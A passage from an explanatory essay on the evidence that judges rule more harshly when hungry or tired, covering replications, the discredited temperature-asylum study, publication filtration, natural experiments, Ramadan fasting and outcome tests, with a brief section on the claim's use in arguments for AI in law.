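The comparison with everyday life is less reliable than it looks, because *d* measures an effect relative to the variation among cases. Suppose a judge scores each request for merit and grants those above a threshold, and that hunger raises the threshold by four points. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the approval rate falls from 65% to 5%. If the standard deviation is 20, the same four-point rise lowers the rate from 65% to 57%. A very large *d* in parole rulings could therefore come from a modest change in the judges, too small to make people drive unsafely. But the judges would have to see nearly all the requests as equally deserving, which is hard to reconcile with the clear effect of previous imprisonments on their rulings.

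People can also fail to notice a large pattern. The board members whom the researchers surveyed had not noticed the decline in these boards' rulings, whatever its cause, even though they were better placed to see it than anyone else. It is therefore risky to assume that an effect this large would already be common knowledge.

Lakens's argument is strongest against the claim that hunger or depletion caused the whole drop. It cannot refute the drop itself, which other researchers have also found in the recorded rulings. It also doesn't apply to causes outside psychology, such as the order in which a clerk calls prisoners, which can produce a difference of any size if the strong cases go first and the weak ones last. An implausibly large effect is therefore a reason to look for confounding and selection, and Lakens considered Glöckner's explanation more plausible than hunger.

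The argument also fails to rule out smaller effects. Glöckner cites an earlier analysis of the depletion literature that, after correcting for unpublished results, put the average effect between −0.10 and 0.25. A *d* of 0.25 would lower a prisoner's chances from 65% to about 54%, and a *d* of 0.10 would lower them to about 61%. The larger drop would go unnoticed in daily life but matter a great deal to the prisoners. Either effect could contribute to a steeper decline produced mostly by scheduling and legal representation.

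### Testing the depletion theory

Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who edited the parole study for its journal, wrote in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that tired and hungry judges tend to fall back on refusing parole. His statement combines three claims: approvals decline during a session, a prisoner's position in the session causes the decline, and the reason is fatigue. Hardly anyone disputes the decline. The objections about lawyers and scheduling concern whether position causes it. To test the claim about fatigue, Daljord and colleagues assumed that the order of the cases was random.

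They gave the original conjecture a more precise form, in which changing the status quo uses up more of a judge's mental resources than leaving things as they are, and food or rest restores those resources. This predicts that approvals will decline within a session and rise again after a break, which they do. Earlier researchers had overlooked a second prediction. If granting parole is more tiring than refusing it, a judge who has granted more requests so far in the session should be less likely to grant the next one than a judge who has heard the same number of cases but granted fewer.

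To test this, Daljord and colleagues fitted a logistic regression much like the original one, with the number of requests granted so far in the session as a separate variable:

log odds of a grant = a constant for each judge − 0.42 × position + 0.36 × grants so far + …

Both coefficients had a standard error of 0.07, so neither is likely to be due to chance. Each refusal multiplies the next prisoner's odds by about 0.66 (the exponential of −0.42), a drop of about a third. Each grant multiplies them by only about 0.94, because the two coefficients then nearly cancel out. According to the theory, grants should have been more tiring than refusals.

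A positive coefficient on earlier grants can arise even if no ruling affects the next. Suppose one judge's approval rate falls slowly during a session and another's falls quickly. By the tenth case, the first judge has granted more requests and is also more likely to grant the next one. In a regression with the same rate of decline for both judges, this difference raises the coefficient on earlier grants. Daljord and colleagues therefore fitted a second model, in which each of the eight judges had a separate rate of decline and a separate response to earlier grants.

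In that model the average response to earlier grants fell from 0.36 to about 0.17. Five judges had positive estimates and three had negative ones. Only two estimates differed clearly from zero, and both were positive, which contradicts the theory. One judge's rulings matched all three predictions, though the estimate was imprecise, and two judges showed no clear decline or recovery. These results are enough to reject the theory as a description of every judge, but they are much weaker evidence about any particular judge, because dividing 1,112 rulings among eight people leaves few for each.

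The test also depends on Daljord and colleagues' assumption that cases came in random order. As with the test for a daily quota, clusters of strong cases would make grants tend to follow grants, even if each grant tired the judge. A defender of the depletion theory could use this to explain away the result, but would then have to give up the assumption that early and late cases were equally strong. Without that assumption, the decline is no longer good evidence that judges become stricter as they tire.

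The test does not rule out a looser theory of fatigue, in which hearing cases may tire judges whichever way they rule, and tired judges may deliberate less and rely more on first impressions. Daljord and colleagues accept that this could explain the decline, but note that it could just as easily have explained an increase if the first impressions had been good. The decline therefore gives the theory little support, and they suggest that a meaningful test may need data on the judges' mental states.

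## What replication showed in other courts and what it cannot show

Nearly all the arguments so far concern the same 1,112 rulings. Researchers have since looked for a similar decline in newer rulings from the Israeli boards and in two American courts, and others have asked whether heat or lost sleep makes judges harsher. How much a repeat study can settle depends on what it changes. Roodman (2025), in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*, uses a classification by the economist Michael Clemens, which has four kinds:

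| Kind of repeat | Data | Method | Premise it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Same sample | Same | Premise 1: whether the pattern is in the record as described |
| Reproduction | New sample from the same population | Same | Premise 1: whether chance produced the pattern |
| Reanalysis | Same population | Different | Premise 2, if the new method deals with a confounder that the old one missed |
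| Extension | Different population | Same | Premise 1 in a new setting, and premise 2 only if that setting lacks the suspected confounder |

Many repeats change both the population and the method, and so fit none of the four exactly.

A correlation can recur in new data because the same confounder is still present. Judge A, who ignores the slot but favours prisoners with lawyers, granted early requests 16 percentage points more often than late ones. If lawyers keep getting the early slots, next year's record will have the same gap. With 1,000 early and 1,000 late cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 20 points. With 100,000 of each, it runs from 15.6 to 16.4. The extra cases make the estimate of the gap more precise, but the slot still has no effect on Judge A's decisions.

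FORRT's *Understanding Replications and Reproductions*, a guide from an open-science organisation, points out that researchers typically say a finding "has been replicated" when a repeat has corroborated it. In Judge A's case, the gap would be replicated in this sense every year, but the influence never would be.

### New rulings from the same boards

Meier and colleagues came closest to reproducing the parole study, using the Israeli boards' case files for 2005, 2006 and 2008. They kept 804 rulings on new parole requests, from 82 days and 17 prisons. The share of requests granted fell from about 60% at the start of a session to about 30%, roughly half the original decline. After adjustment for the recorded traits, each further place in the session lowered a prisoner's chance of parole by 1.38 percentage points, or about 14 points over ten places, compared with nearly 50 in the original regression.

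The new estimate is more than four standard errors from zero, so chance is unlikely to explain it, and premise 1 looks secure for these boards. The replication doesn't make premise 2 any safer, because whatever put weak cases last in the first sample could have done the same in the second. The paper's checks on whether early and late cases are comparable therefore matter more than the repeated decline.

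Of 12 variables the researchers compared across positions, only legal representation was clearly out of balance. Prisoners in the first three places were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer than those heard later, and prisoners with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to get parole. Together, these differences would produce a gap in parole rates of only about 3 points. The researchers also analysed represented and unrepresented prisoners separately and reported sizeable, though less precise, estimates for both groups. The estimate for unrepresented prisoners is useful because a lawyer's punctuality or preparation can't explain a decline in that group.

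Their test of Glöckner's clock-watching explanation is weaker than it appears. If judges put off long cases until after the break, hearings should get shorter as a session goes on. Meier and colleagues found almost no trend, with each later place in the session adding 0.04 minutes (standard error 0.16). But given that margin of error, hearings could have shortened by as much as 2.7 minutes over ten places, which is more than the difference between favourable and unfavourable hearings in the 2011 data. A better argument against Glöckner is that the decline remained when the researchers dropped the last five minutes of every session, or the last three cases, where clock-watching should have the most effect. However, dropping the last three cases did make the estimate smaller.

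Postponements are again a problem because the main analysis leaves them out, although they became more common later in the session. If judges late in a session tended to postpone the stronger cases and refuse the weaker ones, the grant rate among the remaining cases would fall even though nobody's prospects had changed. Meier and colleagues also counted every postponement as a refusal, and their main conclusions held. But with that coding, as in the 2011 study, postponements add to the measured decline.

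The researchers also asked how strong an unrecorded difference between early and late prisoners would have to be to explain the whole decline. They used a method from the economist Emily Oster, which is based on how far an estimate moves when the analyst adds the recorded traits. If sentence length, severity and the other recorded traits explain many of the rulings but barely change the estimate, the analyst infers that unrecorded traits would barely change it either. Selection on unrecorded traits would have to be about 3.3 times as strong as selection on recorded ones to explain the whole decline.

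That is reassuring only if the unrecorded traits resemble the recorded ones. The data don't include what anyone said at the hearings, where mitigating circumstances may have come up. The same calculation would probably have been equally reassuring in 2011, when the data didn't include anything about lawyers.

The paper's main result, on reoffending, gives a further reason for doubt. To test whether early release makes prisoners more or less likely to return to prison, Meier and colleagues treated a prisoner's place in the session as a kind of lottery for parole. Prisoners heard later returned more often, by about one percentage point for each place. The researchers conclude that refusing parole caused the extra reoffending. If so, parole would lower a prisoner's chance of returning to prison by 64 percentage points, yet only about 50% of those who served their full term returned.

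The margin of error is wide, and the true figure could be as low as 13 points. The estimate also applies only to prisoners whose ruling depended on their place in the session, and they may be unusual. The same numbers would also appear if prisoners heard late in a session were worse risks in ways that the judges noticed but the files did not record. Judges would then have refused them more often, and they would have reoffended more often, even if case order had no effect on the rulings.

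### Two American courts

An extension to another country is more informative about premise 2 if the new court schedules cases differently. *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue* (Shroff and Vamvourellis, 2022) studied arraignments in a large American city. An arraignment is the first hearing after an arrest, where the judge either releases the defendant unconditionally or imposes conditions, usually bail. The law required a hearing within 24 hours, so the time of arrest largely determined the time of the hearing. Lunch and dinner were at fixed hours, so a judge could not create a decline by choosing when to stop.

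The data covered 96,318 arraignments before 41 judges between 2010 and 2015. Unadjusted release rates fell by almost 20 percentage points between 9 and 11 in the morning. But the mix of cases also changed over those hours, including the proportions of felonies and of defendants with publicly funded lawyers. Shroff and Vamvourellis adjusted for these and many other traits with a "doubly robust" method. It uses two models, one of when each kind of case is heard and one of how judges decide it. Its estimate is correct if either model is correct, provided the data include every confounder.

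After adjustment, release rates fell by about 6 points both between 10 a.m. and 1 p.m. and between 6 p.m. and the dinner break at 9:15. There were too few cases at the very start of each session for a precise estimate. Rates hardly changed in the sessions after lunch and after dinner.

Judges' leniency did not recover after a meal either. In the half hour after lunch, judges released 0.5 percentage points more defendants than in the half hour before it, with a confidence interval from −2 to 3. This comparison needs weaker assumptions than the rest of the study, because transport and paperwork delays largely determined whether a case came just before or just after the break. It also directly tests the idea that food and rest restore a judge's leniency, and the interval allows for an effect of about 3 points at most. The evidence from dinner is less clear because some judges seem to have worked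 through the meal.

Shroff and Vamvourellis also considered that the easy option for a tired judge might be to agree with the prosecutor rather than to refuse release. In 39,157 cases with a recorded request, the rate of agreement did not change noticeably during a session or after lunch.

The remaining 6-point decline could be a small effect of fatigue or of something the data don't include. Confounding can also hide an effect. If rude defendants came up more often at 3 p.m. than at 5 p.m., and judges released them less often, having fewer of them later in the day could cancel out a tired judge's severity. Shroff and Vamvourellis think such forces are unlikely to balance almost exactly in every session where they found no change.

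*The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior* (Hemrajani and Hobert, 2024) found a larger decline in traffic court records from Pulaski County, Arkansas, for 2019 and 2020. At arraignments, which typically took about a minute, judges dismissed around 30% of charges at the start of a session and under 18% at the end. The study adjusted for the type of offence, the judge, the number of charges, the plea and whether the driver had an attorney. Neither the size of fines nor dismissals at trial varied with the time of the hearing.

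Hemrajani and Hobert had predicted that trials would be different, because a judge spends an hour or two on each and has evidence to weigh. But only 1,793 charges went to trial, so a moderate effect would have been hard to detect. They also acknowledge that they cannot identify the mechanism. A judge who had a rough quota of dismissals in mind, or who felt that a run of dismissals ought to end, could produce the same decline without being tired.

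The main uncertainty is again whether the order of the cases was random. The chief clerk and the attorneys told the researchers that it was, and that neither the number nor the severity of charges affected it. But the judge called cases in the order clerks had processed them. If drivers who arrived early were also more likely to bring a renewed licence or proof of insurance, the early cases would have been stronger. The attorneys' queue in Israel raises the same problem, so a second court with a queue does not resolve it.

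Favorable rulings do not decline over the day in every court. Meier and colleagues mention research on American asylum judges, who heard up to five cases a day and were less likely to grant asylum to earlier applicants than to later ones.

### Asylum rulings on warm days

Outdoor temperature seems much easier to study than case order, because immigration courts set hearing dates long in advance and clerks don't schedule hearings by the weather. *Temperature and Decisions* (2019), by the economists Anthony Heyes and Soodeh Saberian, examined about 207,000 American asylum cases from 2000 to 2004, which judges heard in air-conditioned buildings. It reported that for every 10°F increase in the day's temperature, judges were 1.075 percentage points less likely to grant asylum, a 6.55% drop relative to the average grant rate.

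The finding had passed several placebo tests, in which researchers repeat an analysis with a factor that should have no effect. As Roodman recounts, the association all but disappeared when Heyes and Saberian used the weather from one day or 100 days earlier or later. It also weakened when they used readings from the farthest weather station instead of the nearest. It persisted when they changed the control variables, dropped winter cases or left out the most lenient and the strictest judges.

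Then Spamann (2022), in *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"*, went through the data and code. The immigration court in Arlington, Virginia, had weather readings from Arlington, Texas. The temperatures were averages for 6 a.m. to 4 p.m. in Greenwich, which in winter is 1 a.m. to 11 a.m. on the American east coast. The analysis had dropped all 47,555 cases from 2001 because they had no carbon monoxide readings. And 27% of the supposed decisions were applications that the asylum seekers themselves had withdrawn or abandoned. Spamann corrected these problems one after another and then enlarged the sample:

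| Cumulative change | Effect of 10°F on the grant rate (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Original analysis | −1.07 | 0.27 |
| Correct places and local times | −0.67 | 0.27 |
| Better pollution data, with the 2001 cases restored | −0.48 | 0.24 |
| Only cases that a judge granted or refused | −0.39 | 0.36 |
| Years 1990–2019 instead of 2000–2004 | +0.27 | 0.14 |
| Hearing dates instead of completion dates, and fiscal years | +0.30 | 0.13 |

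The last change matters for premise 2. Heyes and Saberian had used the date on which the court completed each case, which was later than the last hearing in 40% of the cases that judges decided. Spamann suggested to Roodman that a judge who is inclined to refuse may put off the decision to avoid refusing to the applicant's face, then stay indoors on a hot day and catch up on written work. Refusals would then be more common on hot days because the heat affected when the judge finished the paperwork, not what the judge decided. Nobody has shown that this happened often, but using hearing dates avoids the problem.

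In the larger sample, judges granted asylum slightly more often on warm days. The most cautious confidence interval, from −0.01 to 0.82, excludes the original estimate but includes zero, so Spamann did not conclude that heat makes judges generous. Spamann also examined about 470,000 federal sentencing decisions and found that a 10°F difference in temperature changed the probability of imprisonment by 0.12 percentage points, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.35.

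### The reply and Roodman's verdict

Heyes and Saberian (2022) replied in *Correction to "Temperature and Decisions"*, fixing several of the errors but describing their main results as "qualitatively unchanged". They also accepted that the finding did not extend to other periods. Their new estimate for 2000–2004 was −0.97 (standard error 0.48), but they had made a further change by excluding all applicants from China, about a quarter of the cases. Spamann found that the same data and code gave −0.37 (standard error 0.38) with those applicants included.

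Chinese applicants were excluded because many had applied under a special provision for people fleeing forced sterilization or abortion. Heyes and Saberian argued that judges decided these claims by different criteria and on clearer facts. Roodman takes this to mean that judges had less discretion, which would leave less room for the weather to affect their decisions.

However, judges disagreed about Chinese applicants as much as about anyone else. Roodman cites earlier research in which one judge granted asylum to none of them and another to 90%. If judges had no discretion in these cases, temperature should have made no difference, but Roodman found a strong positive association. A simple weighted average of the two estimates above implies about +1.5 points per 10°F. The excluded cases were therefore informative, and they pointed in the opposite direction.

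Roodman also checked a secondary finding, that a California board granted parole less often on warm days. In the corrected analysis for 2012–2015, the effect was −3.57 points per 10°F, with a standard error of 0.85. The same method applied to 2016–2019 gave −0.42, with a standard error of 0.78. If a stable influence of heat had produced the first figure, the second should have been much closer to it.

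Roodman sided firmly with Spamann. Heyes and Saberian had offered no theory of why heat would influence rulings on non-Chinese applicants in 2000–2004 but not rulings in the larger samples. Roodman argued that the only explanation that fitted all the results was that researchers and journals had selected a chance pattern. This conclusion concerns one study and leaves open whether heat affects rulings elsewhere. Research on criminal courts in New South Wales found essentially no effect of temperature. Studies in Texas and India found harsher outcomes on hot days, but neither has had the same scrutiny.

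The decline in favorable parole rulings recurs in new data, but its cause is in doubt. The temperature study had fewer obvious confounders, but the pattern it reported disappeared.

This is also why the placebo tests could not catch the error. Suppose judges refused more applicants on warm days by chance. If an analyst replaced each day's temperature with the temperature 100 days later, the correlation would disappear, just as it would if the effect were real. Placebo tests can expose a confounder such as the season, which would also link rulings to the weather on neighbouring days. They therefore bear on premise 2, but the temperature finding failed at premise 1.

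### How chance patterns get into print

Roodman uses "filtration" for everything that makes striking results more likely to reach readers than dull ones. Part of it happens during the analysis. A researcher has to decide which cases to include, which variables to adjust for and how to measure the weather, and each choice changes the estimate a little. Someone who tries several reasonable options and keeps the one with the clearest result can find an effect in random numbers without meaning to deceive.

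In 1957 the ecologist LaMont Cole demonstrated this with a "unicorn". He generated 120 random numbers, treated them as hourly measurements of the animal's metabolism, and found no clear daily rhythm. Then it occurred to him that the moon rises later each night, so he averaged over 23 hours instead of 24 and smoothed the result. This produced a peak at 3 a.m. Each step had a justification that would have sounded normal in a paper about a real animal.

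The temperature regressions included six weather variables and three pollution variables. In related studies, Heyes and Saberian had presented air pollution as the influence and temperature as a control. Roodman thinks it plausible that they looked at all nine and built the paper around whichever was most clearly significant. If none of nine independent variables has any effect, the chance that at least one will appear significant at the usual 5% level is still 37%.

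Chance alone, even over nine attempts, would not explain the original estimate, which was almost four standard errors from zero. Nine attempts would produce a result that strong by chance less than once in a thousand times, so the coding errors, and perhaps standard errors that were too small, must have contributed. Chance could more easily explain the revised estimate, which is only two standard errors from zero. Nine attempts would produce a result at least that strong about a third of the time, even without counting the choice to exclude Chinese applicants.

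Journals can have the same effect even when every researcher does nothing wrong. If 100 teams each test one factor that has no influence on judges, about five will get a significant result. If journals publish those five and reject the rest, readers will find five studies in favour and none against. Publishing only significant results also exaggerates real effects. With a standard error of 0.48, an estimate has to be at least 0.94 to count as significant, so if the true effect were 0.2, every significant estimate in the right direction would be at least 4.7 times the true effect.

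The bias can also favour critics. Roodman notes that Spamann's comment was probably published partly because it found no effect, since a comment that confirms the original is less interesting. A result's vulnerability to filtration is not evidence of dishonesty, and Heyes has himself published important research on selective reporting in economics.

Cho, Barnes and Guanara reported in 2017 that federal judges gave sentences about 5% longer on the Monday after the clocks go forward, when people have lost an hour of sleep. Spamann (2018), in *Are Sleepy Punishers Really Harsh Punishers?*, found that the published figure came from a different statistical model than the one the article described. The described model gave no significant result, and neither did the model actually used once it accounted for defendants who received no prison time. The original data covered 1992 to 2003, and the effect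 did not appear in sentences from 2004 to 2016.

Corrections of this kind spread slowly. In 2025, Meier and colleagues still cited both the temperature and the clock-change findings as evidence that mood and tiredness make judges harsher.

Publishing a plan before seeing the data gives some protection because it fixes researchers' choices in advance, and Roodman cites evidence that detailed plans reduce the inflation of results. A fresh sample, such as the sentences after 2003, also helps. But neither protects against a confounder. Researchers could publish a perfect plan for measuring the gap in Judge A's rulings, follow it exactly in ten courts with the same kind of clerk, and report every result, but all ten would still be wrong about the slot.

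### Hungry judges as an argument for AI

The quality of this evidence matters outside psychology because people use it to argue for automated decisions. Chatziathanasiou found references to hungry judges throughout the literature on AI in law, in scholarly articles, policy papers and opinion pieces. In one example from 2017, the economist Jennifer Doleac answered concerns about biased algorithms by saying that judges are biased too, and that their decisions depend on whether they are hungry and whether the local football team won.

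Chatziathanasiou objects that the story distorts the comparison between judges and software that predicts reoffending. Such software, including the American program COMPAS, may disadvantage certain groups through variables that correlate with race, its owners may keep its workings secret, and judges may trust it too much. Yet almost any software looks better than a judge whose hunger keeps people in prison. He calls this kind of framing "problem gerrymandering", which means describing a problem selectively so that a favoured solution seems necessary. He argues that if Israel had handed these decisions to an algorithm because of the 2011 study, it would have taken on new risks without fixing an existing problem.

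He also worries about trust in the courts. Far-right populists in Germany have already cited hungry judges to call for harsher sentences and a "diet" for the judiciary, meaning less funding.

Both overstatements still appear in recent papers. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) lists decision fatigue among the biases to which judges are vulnerable, without mentioning the dispute. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024), a study of how AI models classify the outcomes of human rights cases, treats the 2011 letter about lawyers as a rebuttal of the whole idea that hunger affects judges, although the letter did not show that hunger has no effect.

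Chatziathanasiou is right that this evidence cannot support replacing judges with automated systems, and the argument for replacing them would be weak even if the evidence were better. If fatigue did cause the decline, the simplest remedy would be to require more breaks, which Meier and colleagues suggest. An automated system does not get hungry, but its decisions could still depend on other irrelevant factors, such as a loan applicant's religion.

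## When records alone can support a causal claim

Records can support premise 3 when something outside the control of the decision-maker and the parties varied the suspected factor, and the institution's own procedures show that it did. Researchers call this a *natural experiment* because chance or an unrelated rule, rather than an experimenter, assigns the factor. For example, a lottery for hearing slots would make the term in braces in the first section zero, apart from chance, so the raw difference in grant rates would estimate the effect of an early slot.

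Evidence of the lottery has to come from outside the rulings. If the Israeli boards had kept the results of a daily draw, much of the argument about lawyers would have been unnecessary. Instead, researchers had conflicting recollections from several officials.

### Random assignment and cut-offs

Many courts assign cases to judges at random. Over enough cases, each judge in a large court then gets a similar mix, so if one acquits 60% of defendants and another 40%, the choice of judge influences verdicts. Random assignment doesn't show which trait of the judge is responsible. If the lenient judge is older, sleeps better and used to be a defence lawyer, comparing the two judges can't separate the effects of those traits. The order of hearings may also not be random, because a court that assigns judges at random can still hear defendants without lawyers last.

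A rule with a sharp cut-off can also create a natural experiment. Suppose a court appoints a free lawyer for every prisoner with savings below $1,000. Prisoners with $990 and $1,010 should be alike in most respects, but only the first group is sure to have a lawyer. If X is a prisoner's savings and c is the cut-off, the analyst estimates the jump in the grant rate at that point:

lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x]

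The first term is the grant rate as savings approach $1,000 from below, and the second is the rate as they approach it from above. This is called a regression discontinuity design. If the rate drops by 10 percentage points at $1,000, and half of the prisoners just above that amount hire lawyers anyway, then having a lawyer raises the grant rate by about 20 points for those who go without one only because their savings are over $1,000.

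The design fails if prisoners can choose their side of the line. A well-organised prisoner might spend $50 to qualify, and an unusual number of prisoners with savings of $990 would be a warning sign. The design also fails if something else changes at $1,000, such as a waiver of court fees that lets prisoners pay for an expert report. Even when it works, it gives the effect only for prisoners near the line, which may differ from the effect for prisoners with no savings.

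### Comparisons that should show nothing

A *negative control* is a comparison in which the factor should have no effect, so any association must have another source. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds. A negative-control outcome is something the suspected factor cannot affect, and a negative-control exposure is a substitute factor that cannot affect the decision. The placebo tests in the temperature study were the second kind, because they used the weather from other days.

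To detect confounding, a negative control must also be affected by the same confounders as the comparison of interest. Suppose prison staff write a recommendation on each parole request a week before the hearing. The judge's hunger on the day cannot affect it, but a weak case should get a worse recommendation. If recommendations were less favourable for cases heard towards the end of each session, weak cases must have been coming late. The prisoner's month of birth would be useless as a control because it has little to do with anything that makes a case weak, so it would almost certainly show no pattern even if weak cases did come late.

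Even a suitable control can mislead. *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats* points out that opposite biases can cancel out, producing a zero that wrongly suggests there is no bias, and that a non-zero result may come from measurement error or selection instead of confounding. Bots and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand what will count as a null result, since it is easy to stretch the meaning of "close to zero" once the result is known.

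With many negative controls, which are factors that cannot affect the decision, an analyst can estimate how wrong a method tends to be. Suppose the analyst runs the same analysis on 40 of them and, after allowing for chance, the estimates average 3 percentage points instead of zero, with a standard deviation of 4. The factor of interest gives an estimate of 8 points with a standard error of 2, which the usual calculation puts four standard errors from zero. Adjusting for the errors in the controls reduces that figure to (8 − 3)/√(4² + 2²), or about 1.1, which is unremarkable. This calibration assumes that the errors in the 40 controls are representative of the error in the estimate for the factor of interest.

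### Ramadan in the courts of Pakistan and India

Mehmood, Seror and Chen (2023), in *Ramadan Fasting Increases Judicial Leniency in Judges from Pakistan and India*, studied the length of the daily Ramadan fast, which no judge or defendant can control. During Ramadan, healthy adult Muslims neither eat nor drink from dawn to sunset. The Islamic calendar follows the moon, so Ramadan moves through the seasons. The fast is longest in the north when Ramadan falls in summer and longest in the south when it falls in winter. On a single day, the fast can differ by up to two hours between Kupwara, in the far north of India, and Tirunelveli, near its southern tip.

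The abstract gives the sample as roughly half a million criminal cases and 10,000 judges. The main tables contain somewhat fewer, with 372,089 Indian cases from 1997 to 2018, 5,848 Pakistani cases from 1950 to 2016, and about 8,600 judges in all. The regression has this form:

acquittal = η × fasting hours + a × daylight hours + b × Ramadan + district and time effects + …

Fasting hours equal daylight hours during Ramadan and zero in every other month. Because daylight has its own coefficient, η measures how much more an extra hour of daylight matters in Ramadan than in the rest of the year. Another term, b, captures any effect of Ramadan that doesn't depend on day length.

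Courts in both countries assign cases at random among the available judges, subject to workload. Non-Muslim judges therefore hear similar cases on the same days without fasting, and they serve as a negative control for anything else that long Ramadan days might change, such as how tired the lawyers are. Mehmood and colleagues fitted the regression separately for each group:

| Judges | Cases | Change in acquittals per extra hour (percentage points) | Standard error |
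|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, Muslim | 3,849 | +4.2 | 1.9 |
| Pakistan, non-Muslim | 1,997 | +1.2 | 2.6 |
| India, Muslim | 19,995 | +6.7 | 3.7 |
| India, non-Muslim | 352,057 | +3.2 | 2.3 |

With each extra hour of fasting, Muslim judges' acquittal rate rose by nearly a tenth of its average, the opposite of what the hungry-judge theory predicts.

The design is much better than anything available for the parole boards, but the results are less secure. The Indian estimate for Muslim judges narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07). More importantly, the argument depends on the difference between Muslim and non-Muslim judges, and the estimates for non-Muslim judges are also positive. A significant result for one group but not the other doesn't show that the groups differ. If the estimates are independent, the difference is 3.0 points in Pakistan (standard error about 3.2)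 and 3.5 points in India (standard error about 4.3), and neither is clearly different from zero.

The paper's tables include a more direct test for India, in which Mehmood and colleagues put both groups of judges into one regression to see whether longer fasts made Muslim judges less favourable to non-Muslim litigants. Compared with non-Muslim judges, an extra hour of fasting changed Muslim judges' acquittal rate by −0.01 percentage points when the litigant was Muslim and +0.02 when the litigant was not, with standard errors of 0.2 and 0.3. The researchers take this as evidence that fasting does not increase religious bias. But if longer fasts had made Muslim judges more lenient than their colleagues, both numbers should have been clearly positive. Only violent crimes, which make up just 5,215 of the Indian cases, showed a hint of this, at +0.9 points (standard error 0.5).

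Other months provide another negative control, since day length should not matter in the same way when nobody is fasting. In Pakistan, there was no comparable effect in the three months on either side of Ramadan. In India, the estimate for Muslim judges was 10.4 points per hour in Ramadan (standard error 5.5) and 11.0 points two months later (standard error 4.2). Mehmood and colleagues describe this as an effect that persists after Ramadan, but something else about the time of year could also have affected both months.

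The causal claim therefore rests mainly on the Pakistani result. Wu (2026), in *A Computational and Robustness Reproduction of "Ramadan Fasting Increases Leniency in Judges"*, reran the original code, found no errors and obtained the same main estimates. The Pakistani estimate was also robust to changes in the control variables, but it lost significance when Wu clustered the standard errors by month to allow for similarities among cases decided in the same month. Such similarities are a reasonable concern because cases in the same Ramadan share nearly the same length of fast. Ramadan is one month in twelve, so only about 320 of the Muslim judges' 3,849 cases would fall within it, spread over 67 years, and these are not 320 independent trials.

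Even with random assignment, judges also have some control over when a case ends. If they postponed difficult convictions during long fasts, the acquittal rate for those days would rise without any change in a verdict. Similarly, a judge who watches the clock can create a decline in favorable rulings before lunch. Mehmood and colleagues found no change in the number of cases that judges decided per day, which makes large-scale postponement unlikely. Their check on delays is too imprecise to help, because in India an extra hour of fasting was associated with 104 more days of delay for Muslim judges, with a standard error of 79.

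### Hunger or the whole observance

Even if the Pakistani estimate is correct and longer fasts do cause more acquittals, hunger may not be the cause. A longer fast also means more thirst, a shorter night and more hours of deliberate self-restraint, and Ramadan is also a time for prayer and reflection. All of these change together as day length varies. The records also don't show which judges fasted, since the researchers inferred religion from names and fasting hours from sunrise and sunset.

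In the news report *Judges fasting for Ramadan are more lenient* (2023), Mehmood, one of the researchers, suggested clemency as the explanation and compared it to "the spirit of Christmas among Christians". He said the Pakistani judges he spoke to all agreed that they were too lenient during Ramadan.

Mehmood and colleagues tried to separate two versions of the religious explanation. Ramadan might make judges generous regardless of the evidence, or more careful. In India, higher courts overturned about 22% of the decisions they reviewed. For each extra hour of fasting, the rate for Muslim judges fell by about one percentage point relative to other judges. The researchers take this as a sign that decisions did not get worse. But in their model, indiscriminate generosity would lead higher courts to overturn more acquittals and fewer convictions. The main analysis combines both kinds of reversal,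 so a fall in the overall rate is compatible with either explanation.

They also found that longer fasts did not lead to more reoffending by people whom Muslim judges had acquitted. This is reassuring only if those judges acquitted extra defendants, and the direct comparison in India showed almost no extra acquittals outside violent crime.

So the study is reasonable evidence against the idea that going without food always makes judges harsher. It cannot show the effect of hunger alone, because clemency might outweigh a real tendency to become harsher. Hearing times would help separate the two, since hunger should change rulings between morning and late afternoon during Ramadan, while a general spirit of clemency should be present all day.

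### Judging decisions by what happened later

Researchers have long used outcomes such as reoffending as evidence of discrimination. The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing the results of decisions across groups instead of the decisions themselves. If a bank's minority borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally reliable minority applicants. This *outcome test* is attractive because the analyst does not need to know everything the bank knew about each applicant.

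Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, show how the outcome test can go wrong. Discrimination in Becker's sense means applying a different threshold to each group, so it concerns people close to the threshold. The test instead uses the average outcome of everyone who passed, which also depends on how widely risk varies within each group.

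For example, suppose a judge releases any defendant whose risk of reoffending is below 40%, whichever group the defendant belongs to. Each group has 1,000 defendants with an average risk of 30%:

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants and their risk | 500 at 5%, 500 at 55% | 500 at 25%, 500 at 35% |
| Released | 500 | 1,000 |
| Released defendants who reoffend | 25 | 300 |
| Failure rate among those released | 5% | 30% |

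The judge applies the same threshold to both groups, but releases half of group X and all of group Y, and the released members of group X reoffend far less often. This happens because safe defendants are easy to tell from dangerous ones in group X, while everyone in group Y is close to average. The release and reoffending rates alone would wrongly suggest that the judge was stricter with group X.

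The test can even suggest bias against the wrong group. Simoiu and colleagues describe two hypothetical police forces with identical records. Officers in both search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% of their searches of red drivers and 44% of their searches of blue drivers. The first force searches red drivers when the estimated chance of finding contraband exceeds 30%, and blue drivers when it exceeds 35%, so it is harsher on red drivers. The second uses thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, so it is harsher on blue drivers. No analysis of the search and success rates alone could tell the two forces apart.

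They solve this by estimating the thresholds and the spread of risk together, using 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest police departments in North Carolina. To do this, they assume that risk follows a particular family of curves and that racial and departmental differences combine in a simple way. These assumptions replace the random assignment that a natural experiment would rely on, and the stop data cannot confirm them.

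Outcome tests also miss some real influences. Suppose a judge uses race as an accurate predictor of reoffending and then applies the same risk threshold to everyone. Defendants at the threshold will reoffend at the same rate in both groups, so even a perfect test of the threshold would find no difference. Yet changing the race of a defendant near the threshold would change the ruling, so premise 3 would be true.

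### Bail judges in New York

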